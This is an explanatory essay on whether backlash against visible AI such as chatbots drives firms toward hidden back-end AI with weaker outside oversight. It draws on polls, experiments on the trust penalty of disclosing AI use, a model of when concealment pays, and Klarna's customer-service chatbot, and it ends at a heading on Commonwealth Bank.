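# Does public backlash push AI into less visible and less overseeable roles?

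## The claim and how it can be tested

A *visible use* of artificial intelligence is one that the people it affects can see or are told about by the operator, such as a customer-service chatbot. A *back-end use* runs inside an organisation's own processes, and the people affected see only its results. Examples include programs that score loan applications, flag suspicious payments or set the order of posts in a feed. The most conspicuous visible AI is *personified*, meaning that its makers present it to users as a person-like character, with a name, a voice or a conversational manner.

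Many people dislike AI, and some resist it by refusing to use it, complaining, boycotting, protesting, voting or pressing for laws. *Backlash* means such resistance when it becomes organised or widespread. The *displacement claim* is that backlash against visible AI causes organisations to use more AI in back-end roles, where oversight is weaker. *Oversight* here means the power of people outside the operator to know that a system exists, inspect it, contest its decisions and force it to change. If the claim is true, public pressure that removes chatbots from help pages may also lead organisations to automate more back-office decisions, over which the public has less say.

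Some business advice already follows this reasoning. Business of Tech (2026), a newsletter for firms that manage small companies' computer systems, says that automated billing or scheduling doesn't reduce customers' trust in a business, because they never see it, while a support bot or a synthetic voice does. It recommends an arrangement in which "the human stays in front, the machine runs behind".

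### Four links

Spelled out, the claim is a causal chain:

1. People's objections make visible AI costly to the operator, in sales, trust or legal trouble.
2. Operators cut their visible use.
3. They use more AI out of sight, and they do so because of the objections.
4. Outsiders end up with less oversight than they had before.

The claim depends on several steps, any of which can fail. A company may keep its chatbot despite a boycott. It may replace the chatbot with people, in which case AI has not moved to another role. It may expand its scoring models that same year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and those models may be more closely supervised than the chatbot was. Causation is the hardest step to establish, because public hostility and back-end use could both rise for a decade, and a graph of the two would look the same whether or not one drove the other.

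Operators also have an easier option, which is to keep the AI and drop the label. Business of Tech relays an executive's story of a company that removed the word "AI" from the top tiers of its pricing page, left the features unchanged and sold more. Customers lost information, but the AI stayed in the same role, so the story supports the part of the claim about oversight but not the part about growth.

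### How strong the backlash is

U.S. polls show broad concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021 those shares were 37% and 18%. Concern rose most among adults under 30, from 31% to 55%. Gallup's results have changed less steadily. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

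Question wording affects these numbers considerably. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found that all leaned negative. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people took it and fewer chose the positive one, only 9% in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. In a Quinnipiac poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm. Roser also notes that Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the level of concern today is more certain than the exact size of the rise.

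Use of AI grew along with concern about it, so the polls do not establish that being visible has become a disadvantage for AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. People can dislike AI and still use it because it is convenient or because they feel they must. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* mentions a 20-year-old student who felt obliged to learn AI, against her own ethics, to compete for jobs. Personified AI in the narrow sense has a small audience, since only 4% told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support.

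The displacement claim therefore needs evidence that particular operators lost something when people saw they were using AI, not just evidence of general opinion. One such loss is the disclosure penalty, a drop in trust, liking or sales after someone says that AI was used. Another is customers leaving because they want a human agent.

### What people object to

Under the one word "backlash" there are several complaints, and moving AI out of sight answers only some of them.

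Moving AI into less visible roles answers the complaint about talking machines and synthetic people fairly well. The polling closest to the displacement claim is in Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026). Three in four adults found it acceptable for a business to use AI to help employees brainstorm or draft an advertisement, but only 53% accepted its use for the final text, images or video. When AI supplied the people or voices in the advertisement, 62% of adults called it unacceptable, as did 73% of those under 30. Acceptance drops as the AI comes closer to the audience and looks more like a person.

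AI-made content also draws backlash. Nearly half of Gallup's respondents had a negative view of AI-made advertisements in general, while 19% had a positive one. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans think it is important to be able to tell whether a person or a machine made a picture, video or text, and that many doubt they can. In the same survey, most did not want AI involved in religion or matchmaking, but 70% would give it at least a small role in searching for financial crimes and 74% in forecasting the weather.

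Those numbers would give an operator a reason to prefer back-office uses, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Gallup asked about uses that the business clearly disclosed, so the 75% who accepted a back-end use might not accept a secret one. Pew's items differ in subject as well as visibility, and a person may think AI is suited to weather but not to marriage, regardless of how visible it is. People also worry about things they cannot see. Of thirteen areas in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), the worst-rated was personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected AI to do harm and 6% expected it to do good.

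Job loss is a different kind of complaint, because hiding AI from customers would not resolve it. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and 79% told Gallup they expected the same over the next ten. A program that processes invoices can replace a clerk just as a chatbot can replace a call-centre agent, and the clerk will notice even if customers don't. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, traces the public's hostility to a broader, long-standing suspicion of companies, governments and the technology industry. If he is right, making AI less visible would do little to reduce the hostility, because much of that suspicion is about secrecy.

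Resistance is most organised against data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Gallup's March 2026 survey, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that 71% of respondents opposed having one built locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) cites Data Center Watch figures showing that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 US projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, and that there were 833 organised opposition groups in 49 states.

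This opposition to data centres has a measurable cost, but it does not fit the displacement claim. A companion chatbot and a fraud filter may run in the same data centre. Blocking it raises the cost of both, and perhaps slows AI development as a whole, but gives operators no reason to prefer the filter. Much of the opposition is also not about AI. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half named the use of resources such as water and energy, and others named pollution, traffic, land and utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. In January, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) had found that 39% considered the centres mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good, while more people saw benefit than harm to local jobs.

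The Annenberg figures most clearly distinguish opposition to local data centres from pessimism about AI. Between a survey that ended in March and another in June and July, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. (Annenberg's totals are lower than Gallup's partly because a quarter of its respondents chose a neutral answer.) Among heavy users of AI, 29% were pessimistic about the technology, compared with 54% of people who never used it, yet similar shares of the two groups opposed a local data centre (60% and 64%).

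Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, reads the evidence differently and interprets opposition to data centres as part of a wider objection to the pace and terms of AI development. That may be true of many activists. But the displacement it predicts is geographical, with developers who are blocked in one town building in another state or country, perhaps one with weaker public review. This could weaken oversight even if AI did not shift from visible roles, such as chatbots, to less visible ones, such as scoring models.

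### Seeing a system and having power over it

The last link in the chain is the assumption that less visible AI gets less oversight. This is often true, but seeing a system is different from having power over it. It therefore helps to split oversight into four powers: to know that the system exists, to inspect how it works, to contest its decisions, and to make the operator change it.

The split follows a standard account of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies to 43 disputes over AI. In Bovens's account, an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Each step can fail by itself. Canada's federal government publishes a register of its AI systems, so citizens can know about them, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a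 study that describes the register as visibility without contestability. In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), an algorithm rejects a woman's loan application, and she learns that the reason is a short credit history and too much debt. The explanation doesn't let her check the data, test whether different figures would have changed the outcome, or compare herself with similar applicants, all of which she would need to do to contest the decision.

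*Access Denied* (2025) points out that European data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit an algorithm but lack the staff or money to do it. Even a full inspection doesn't guarantee a remedy. *Beyond Explanation* counts six cases involving online platforms in which the algorithms were fully scrutinized but the claims failed on points of legal doctrine.

A dispute in Idaho shows that people can have one of the four powers without having the others. The state used a formula to set the care budgets of people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Recipients knew about the formula because their budgets fell. When they asked to see how it worked, Idaho called it a trade secret. They then argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement for the formula. Pi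 and colleagues found that, fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully put the replacement in place.

Visibility and oversight therefore make two separate scales, and every combination of them occurs.

| | Little outside oversight | Substantial outside oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **People affected can see the AI** | A private companion chat: the user knows it is AI, and regulators cannot see the conversation | A driverless taxi: passers-by see it, and its operator must report accidents to the state |
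| **People affected cannot see the AI** | Idaho's Medicaid formula, while the state kept its workings secret | A bank's credit model: customers never see it, and banking supervisors examine it |

The cells are approximate. Pi and colleagues record that Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, at first did not mention in its report to California regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian, so even substantial oversight depends on what the operator discloses. Character.AI, a companion-chat company, introduced age checks after families sued it, so outsiders had some power to force change even though they could not inspect the chats.

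A firm that gives up a companion chatbot and puts its engineers to work on credit models moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The public sees less of the firm's AI but has more power over it, so this move does not support the displacement claim. Only a move into the bottom-left cell would produce the loss that the claim predicts.

When an AI system is public, its users notice faults and complain, journalists report the complaints, and the company often fixes the product. No statute replaces this effect of visibility. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that AI used only inside a company produces no such signals. Where the law gives outsiders no right to know about a system, their power to know comes mainly from its visibility, and the other three powers are hard to use without that knowledge.

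### Two rival explanations

Back-end AI could grow, and outsiders could lose track of it, without backlash pushing AI out of public-facing roles. The simplest alternative explanation is that using machines to sort, score and forecast saves money, which firms would want even if the public adored chatbots. History supports this view. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes a sharp, recent turn to conversation after a long period in which AI was built into specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and FourCastNet, which forecasts weather. On that account, AI started in the back office, and its growth there needs no special cause.

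Companies could also have reason to keep their most advanced systems private without any consumer hostility. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected public release. The advantage they cited was faster research for the company that held the model.

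The other alternative is that backlash reaches hidden systems too, once somebody exposes them. Students saw only the grades that Britain's A-level algorithm produced in 2020, yet their protests forced its withdrawal. Pi and colleagues name four disputes that ended within the year they began. Two concerned chatbots, and two concerned back-end systems: the A-level algorithm and a Stanford University formula for distributing Covid vaccines. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, found that large, targeted audits were highly effective in getting them to do so. Exposure may even do more harm than disclosure, since in experiments reported in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

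Pi and colleagues drew their cases from news reports, court papers and a public database of AI incidents, so, as they acknowledge, their sample misses disputes that nobody publicised. It also cannot include hidden systems that nobody exposed. Their cases suggest that systems escape more easily when their harm is hard to trace. Protest worked quickly where the harm was immediate and easy to trace, as with a wrong grade. It has worked slowly against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers, because the alleged discrimination is spread over thousands of people who each saw only a rejection. Operators under challenge also often turned to secrecy, by claiming trade secrets or resisting requests for documents. This is related to displacement because, although the objection does not move the AI, it gives the operator a reason to keep outsiders from examining it.

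### Evidence that would tell them apart

All three accounts can be partly true, of different firms or even of the same firm. But they lead to different expectations about timing, the reasons operators give, and places where nobody objected.

If objections push AI into the back office, back-end use should grow faster after an objection, especially in the firms that faced it. If back-end use grows because it is profitable, the growth should follow falling costs and better models, and should often begin before the objections. If exposure brings backlash against hidden systems too, their use should shrink after a scandal. National opinion data are too general for this test. Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of respondents mainly concerned about AI went from 38% to 52%. That share has hardly moved since, while AI use of every kind has grown. A usable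 test needs a dated event, such as a boycott, a new labelling rule or a withdrawn product, and a record of what the operator did before and after it.

Stated reasons are the most direct evidence, but they need the most care. The advice in Business of Tech proves that someone is recommending displacement to businesses, but not that any client followed it. Companies also have motives to misdescribe what they do. A company that scraps a bad chatbot would rather say that its customers prefer human contact than admit that the chatbot worked badly, and one that was hiding AI from its customers would be unlikely to announce it. An internal document or testimony under oath would be much stronger evidence than a press release, while a company's silence is weak evidence either way.

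Where the data exist, the strongest test is to compare the growth of back-end AI with and without backlash. If it grows just as fast in a market that saw no backlash, then backlash is not what makes it grow. Pew has found less concern than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries it has polled, according to the summary in NASCUS's *ICYMI* (2026), so some of these countries could serve as comparisons. However, countries also differ in their laws and industries, and low concern does not necessarily mean consent. Gradient Flow suggests that the quieter public in China may be more resigned to AI than pleased with it. Comparing firms within one country that sell to the public with firms in the same trade that sell only to other businesses would avoid some of these problems.

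For any single case, the chain and its rivals come down to four questions:

1. What did people object to?
2. Did the visible use shrink?
3. Did hidden use grow, and did it grow because of the objection?
4. What happened to outsiders' power to know of the system, inspect it, contest its decisions and change it?

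## What it costs to admit using AI

Researchers measure the disclosure penalty with experiments. They show or describe the same work to different groups, tell only some groups that the maker used AI, and compare how much each group trusts the maker or would pay for the work.

### Thirteen experiments on trust

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In all 13, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, people placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. According to the University of Arizona, where both researchers teach, students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. The experiments also covered supervisors, subordinates,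 analysts and investment funds, according to the newsletter of the journal that published the work (OBHDP, 2025).

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it. Trust also fell among participants who used AI often, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law requiring everyone to disclose would not protect those who comply from losing trust.

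Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), attribute the loss of trust to lost legitimacy, meaning that observers no longer see the person's conduct as proper for the setting. They divide this into three doubts: whether the person works in the normal way (typicality), whether they put in effort (commitment), and whether the result reflects their own judgement (authenticity). They first found these worries in people's written answers about AI use. They then ran an experiment with short invented scenarios, in which disclosure lowered perceived typicality, commitment and authenticity in turn, and trust along with them. In one of their examples, a personnel manager tells colleagues that ChatGPT helped to shortlist job candidates. Even if the shortlist is good, colleagues may feel that the manager skipped the part of the job that needed a person.

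Some of these doubts are likely to last longer than others. Using AI will stop looking unusual once most people do it, but it could still look like a lack of effort. Schilke and Reimann leave open whether the penalty will fade. So far it has shown little sign of fading in creative writing, where researchers from Wharton, Michigan and New York University ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. *The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary, reports that telling readers AI wrote or helped to write a piece lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, and that the effect held steady throughout the studies. The effect was statistically small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

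### Readers and managers

The amount of detail in a label also matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave people news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read unlabelled articles. One group then read articles with a single line about AI at the top. The other group saw a short paragraph that described what the AI had done, said that a human had checked the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

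The one-line label did no measurable harm to trust. The detailed label lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 on a scale that runs to 15, and left trust in political articles unchanged. After each session, readers decided whether they would subscribe to the outlet. Half said yes when there was no label, 44% after the one-line label and 28% after the detailed one. With only 34 people in the analysis, the drop to 28% falls just short of statistical significance, but the drop to 22% for largely AI-written articles with detailed labels is significant. Yet 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed label. An outlet that gave more weight to subscriptions than to readers' stated preferences would choose the vaguer one-line label, which gives outsiders less to check.

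People also penalise work they believe involved AI, whether or not it did. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people trained in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers. The summaries were written by the papers' human authors, written by a language model, or written by the human authors and edited by a language model. One group was told which was which and another had to guess. The guessers were confident but could not reliably tell the versions apart. Readers rated the AI-edited summaries highest, but they also favoured whatever they took to be human work. They rated the fully AI-written summaries lowest, but this is weak evidence about current systems because the study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

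Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found a much larger effect among managers in a 2026 study in *The Leadership Quarterly*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*. Workers wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. A manager then chose between relying on that report and paying to verify it. Relying on an honest report earned the manager $1.50, relying on an exaggerated one earned nothing, and verifying left the manager with $1.00. A manager who cared only about money should therefore rely on the report if it is more than two-thirds likely to be honest.

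The 392 full-time managers were told only whether detection software had classed the post as the worker's own writing, AI text or plagiarism, and did not see the post itself. Their predicted chance of relying on the report was 68% when the post was classed as the worker's own writing, 24% for AI text and 11% for plagiarism. The drop remained after the researchers allowed for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was. Managers who used AI themselves were no more forgiving.

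The gap between 68% and 24% probably overstates the usual penalty for admitting AI use. The managers had to judge a claim about time, and a worker who lets AI write the post has an obvious temptation to exaggerate how long it took. The managers also learned about the AI from a detector, so the game measures the penalty for known AI use more than the penalty for admitting it. The University of Arizona experiments suggest that being exposed by someone else is more damaging than admitting it yourself.

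Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan* that the penalty persisted when an employer merely allowed AI, but shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the employer explicitly encouraged it. This fits the legitimacy account, since an employer that encourages AI use presents it as normal.

### What happened on Kickstarter

Most of this evidence comes from studies that used ratings or small stakes. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied real pledges on Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects that do not exist yet. In August 2023 Kickstarter began requiring creators to say specifically how they use AI, much as the video-game shop Steam does with game makers.

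Wang and Liang searched project descriptions for keywords to identify projects that used AI, before and after the rule. They then compared the change in funding for those projects with the change for all other projects. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes effects common to all projects, such as those of a weak economy. The rule reduced the money AI projects raised by an estimated 39.8% and their number of backers by an estimated 23.9%. Because funding fell by more than the number of backers, the remaining backers seem to have pledged less each.

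With this method, anything else that affected only AI projects at about the same time would look like an effect of the rule. Public opinion may be one such factor, because Americans' concern about AI rose sharply around then. The keyword search also counts projects as made without AI if their creators used it but didn't say so. The size of the loss is therefore less certain than its direction, which agrees with the experiments.

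Kickstarter projects that relied more on AI lost more. Specific, credible disclosures reduced the loss, and very upbeat ones increased it. In four follow-up experiments with edited versions of real Kickstarter disclosures, Wang and Liang traced these effects to suspicions that the creator lacked skill and was misleading people about the AI. Clear detail eased both suspicions. Detail had the opposite effect on the news readers, possibly because backers need to know whether a stranger can deliver a product, while a news reader who sees a list of editorial steps done by AI mainly learns that there were many. The Kickstarter result deserves more weight because the news experiment was small.

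### When hiding pays

If disclosing AI use costs money, some people will hide it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model this choice for creators on a platform, such as YouTube, that requires them to label AI content. Each creator can work without AI, use it and label the result, or use it and hide it. In the model, AI makes the work cheaper and may make it better or worse. Viewers value labelled work at a fraction of its quality, and that fraction varies with the kind of content. If the platform's detector finds hidden AI, viewers apply the same discount plus another for the concealment, and the platform adds a penalty.

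In this model, creators whose viewers mind AI least label their use of it, and those with moderately hostile viewers hide it. Creators with the most hostile viewers avoid AI altogether, because they would lose the most if detected. This pattern holds only while AI is of middling value. Once AI is good and cheap enough, every creator uses it, and those with the most hostile viewers hide it too. The platform then earns most by setting no penalty for hidden AI use, because a penalty would lower the value of content from which it takes a commission.

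The choice between labelling and hiding is easier to see in a simplified version of Wu and colleagues' model. This version ignores production costs and the platform's commission and penalty, and assumes the creator has already used AI. The work is worth 1 if nobody knows about the AI. Labelled work keeps a share *f* of that value. If the creator hides the AI use, it is discovered with probability *p* (they use a different letter), and the work then keeps only *f* times *k*, where *k* is below 1.

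- Labelling earns *f*.
- Hiding earns (1 − *p*) + *pfk* on average.

Hiding pays when the second amount is larger, which rearranges to:

*p* < (1 − *f*) / (1 − *fk*)

Suppose that labelled work keeps 60% of its value (*f* = 0.6) and that work exposed after hiding AI use keeps half of that, or 30% (*k* = 0.5). The threshold is then 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. A creator with a 50% chance of exposure earns 0.65 on average by hiding and 0.60 by labelling. These values are illustrative, and the table gives the threshold for others.

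| Share of value that labelled work keeps (*f*) | Hiding pays below this chance of exposure, if exposure halves what is left (*k* = 0.5) | The same, if exposure makes the work worthless (*k* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 57% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 60% |

The right-hand column shows that reputation is a limited deterrent. Even if exposure destroys the work's whole value, a creator with *f* = 0.6 still does better by hiding AI use unless the chance of exposure reaches 40%. Fines can deter more, because they can exceed the work's value. With *k* = 0.5, a fine equal to that value would lower the threshold from 57% to about 24%.

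When exposure is almost impossible, hiding AI use is the better choice for any *f* below 1, even if the penalty for disclosure is small. Much back-end work is close to this case. A reader can suspect AI use when a paragraph is too smooth, but a rejected loan applicant sees only the refusal. The published model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a detector that is right more than half the time. This reasoning also assumes that no outsider has the right to inspect how the work was done. An examiner who can demand a bank's records raises *p* even if the output contains no clue.

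### Why employees keep quiet

Employees face the same choice, and many hide their AI use. In a survey by Slack, a workplace messaging company, 48% of workers preferred to keep it from their managers, according to Ynetnews' *Half of employees hide their use of AI from managers*. Slack has an interest in the subject because it sells AI tools, but academic work finds similar fears. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 497 people imagined doing a work task with either generative AI or an ordinary software tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to mention the tool.

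The managers' behaviour in Meyers and Bigman's game suggests that such fears are realistic. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers, who found that workers who mistrust their organisation are less open about using AI. Managers who use AI lose trust too. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* summarises a study in which 83% of respondents thought a manager sincere when AI had helped only lightly with an email, and 40% when it had helped a lot. Respondents were more lenient about emails that only passed on facts, and about their own use of AI.

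Hiding AI use may be hard on workers. International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) covers a survey in which those who concealed their AI use were more likely to report burnout, though overworked people may simply be more likely to use AI secretly.

When employees hide their AI use, it becomes less visible without any decision by the company. This also weakens oversight early, since a company cannot tell a customer or a regulator about a use it does not know of. Schilke and Reimann warn in their 2026 paper that the penalty for admitting AI use can encourage concealment and falls on those who follow disclosure rules. However, the hidden AI mostly does the same work as before, such as drafting an email, so its role has not changed.

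### Suspicion of unlabelled work

In the simplified model, hidden AI keeps its full value until someone exposes it, but buyers can also mark down everything that lacks a label. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for this in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers alleged AI authorship in 4.4% of them. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (only 13 of 37 reviews) and 5.7% for gardening books. Reviewers of the gardening books pointed to authors who did not seem to exist and pictures that looked machine-made. One book kept an average of 4.1 stars while half of its critical reviews alleged AI.

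Some of those reviewers were probably wrong, and some used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Even wrong guesses reduce the benefit of hiding AI use. If suspicion takes 10% off the value of all unlabelled work, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 57% to 50%. If it takes off 40%, unlabelled work is worth no more than labelled work.

Suspicion on Amazon seems far from that level. Dibia's figures cover the most prominent complaints about a book and leave out its satisfied readers, so suspicion among all readers is probably rarer than 4.4%. Dibia also cites research by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran AI detectors over 14,419 self-published novels and matched the results to sales records. Books with substantial AI text, none of which disclosed it, sold in commercial quantities and took top ranks from books without it. Hiding AI use therefore appears to be profitable,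 at least in that market.

Disclosing AI use does not always hurt. Wang and Liang cite a study of short videos in which disclosure made people more willing to engage, particularly when the AI seemed capable, and another in which people still trusted a cloned voice after learning it was AI. Half of the news readers in Prajod and colleagues' experiment said they would think well of an outlet for disclosing. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people already knew about the AI, so clearing up suspicion does not generally prevent the loss of trust. The exceptions seem to occur when the AI does something visibly useful or when the disclosure answers a question the audience already had.

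### From experiments to firms

The displacement claim follows from these experimental findings only if they also hold for the kinds of work AI does out of sight, and if firms respond by moving AI into that work.

Most of the experiments concern text, images and advertisements, but a few come closer to AI that scores people. Students in Schilke and Reimann's research trusted a professor less for grading with AI. In earlier research that Wang and Liang describe, employees who learned that AI had produced their performance feedback trusted it less, worried more about being replaced, and later learned less and performed worse. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) reports that explaining how an automatic grader worked made students think it more accurate but did not make them more willing to let it grade them on a test. So people also dislike AI that judges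 them, at least when they know about it. That gives operators a motive to keep such scoring quiet, but they would still face public dislike if it became known. None of these experiments tested uses such as routing parcels or forecasting stock, which customers may not care about.

The people in the experiments could also punish the maker directly, by withholding trust, a pledge or a subscription. People affected by back-end AI often have no such way to punish the company using it. For example, a bank buys a fraud filter, but it is a customer whose payment gets blocked. The bank may lose little by disclosing the filter, and it may not disclose it simply because no one with power over the bank asks.

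A firm also has to hide its use of AI for longer than a freelancer does for a single illustration. Former staff or suppliers may reveal it, and lawsuits can make the firm's documents public. If the chance of exposure is 5% each year, it is about 40% over ten years, although the firm gets the full benefit of using AI secretly until it is exposed.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a disclosure penalty moves AI into less visible roles. The penalty makes visible AI less profitable without making a credit model or a warehouse forecast more profitable. It can push AI into the back office only if the two uses compete for something scarce, such as engineers, computing budget or managers' attention, or if the firm has a job that AI could do either in front of customers or behind an employee. A support department, for example, can let a chatbot answer the customer or have AI draft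 the answer for a human agent to send.

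## Customer service and hiring: what companies did when people objected

Customer service is a good place to test the displacement claim because a support department can choose between a chatbot and human agents assisted by AI. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has tried both, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has talked about the results more than most executives would.

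### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna started with a less visible use of AI. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said that service agents already had an AI "co-pilot" that helped them work faster before a chatbot dealt with customers on its own. The chatbot followed in early 2024. Klarna announced that in one month the chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people and solved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven.

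The objections were mostly about jobs. In a podcast interview covered by Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski recalled that people accused Klarna of laying off staff because of AI. He answered that Klarna had only bought less work from outside suppliers, whose agents moved on to other clients. Klarna did not employ those agents, so its assurance that none of them lost a job is weak evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that Klarna also posted about using AI in its marketing, which reduced its need for photographers, and met what Siemiatkowski called a "violent reaction online". Moving the AI out of customers' sight would not have addressed either complaint, because the agents and photographers would still have lost the work.

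In May 2025 Klarna seemed to give in. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported that Siemiatkowski thought cost-cutting had gone too far, and that the company planned to recruit people so customers could always reach a human. Ivanova's *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025) quoted him admitting that focusing too much on cost had produced "lower quality".

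The details looked less like a retreat from AI. Only two of the new agents had started work, and Klarna hoped that recruits like them would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it used through suppliers, so they would not be taking over the chatbot's work. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and that, apart from hiring these agents, it still did not replace employees who left.

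A week later Siemiatkowski said that the headlines were wrong and that the chatbot was getting more work (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Klarna CEO*). Klarna's own figures support him. They come from its launch publicity, its filing for a stock-market listing (described by The Information), the interview with Kantrowitz, and an earnings call (covered by Customer Experience Dive).

| Date or period | Full-time agents whose work the chatbot did | Saving |
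|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 700 | $40 million expected for the year |
| 2024, from the listing filing | more than 800 | $39 million |
| May 2025 | about 800 | not given |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million, period not given |

All of these are the company's estimates, though the filing deserves more trust than the publicity because investors can sue over false statements in it. The chatbot's work grew quickly at first, then slowly. It handled two-thirds of chats in its first month and the same share in May 2025.

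Klarna's AI assistant came to handle harder questions. At launch it could not tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services, but by 2025 it could. In that respect, a visible use of AI gave customers some information about a decision they could not see being made.

Klarna now has AI answer the easy questions and presents human help as a superior service. Its CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, predicted that help from a real person will become "a VIP thing", for which customers may pay extra (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025, *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future*). In November 2026 the company added a second visible assistant. Customers can reach it through WhatsApp and iMessage (Klarna, 2026, *From returns to restaurant bookings*), and its tasks include shopping, bookings and returns (EconoTimes, 2026, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to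 a Small Group*).

So Klarna's AI kept answering most customers directly, rather than being removed or moved behind a human agent, and customers who ask can now speak to a person. Klarna introduced the co-pilot that assists its human agents before the complaints, so they cannot be the reason for it.

A rough calculation suggests that Klarna had little reason to withdraw the chatbot. Its annual revenue was between $3 billion and $4 billion, based on the $1.24 million per employee it reported at the end of 2025 and a staff of about 3,000. The $39 million saved in 2024 is about 1% of this. The break-even point is higher than 1% because lost sales also remove some costs, but if the chatbot drove away several per cent of Klarna's business, it would cost more than it saved. Klarna's satisfaction scores show no sign of such a loss, and keeping a small group of human agents for dissatisfied customers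 costs far less than giving up the chatbot.

AI use probably did grow elsewhere at Klarna. Edgecliffe-Johnson describes video calls in which the company asked groups of 200 employees where technology could remove inefficiencies. Klarna credits AI-enabled productivity for an 8% fall in operating expenses from late 2022 to late 2025, while revenue doubled and the number of employees fell by 49%. The obvious motive is to cut costs. Klarna also advertised this internal use to investors, so a company may have reason to publicise back-end AI to one audience even when another dislikes it.

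Outsiders can examine the chatbot more easily than the co-pilot, which customers can't try for themselves. Ivanova recounts that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the chatbot in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's documents and soon passed him to a human.

### Commonwealth Bank and its voice bot

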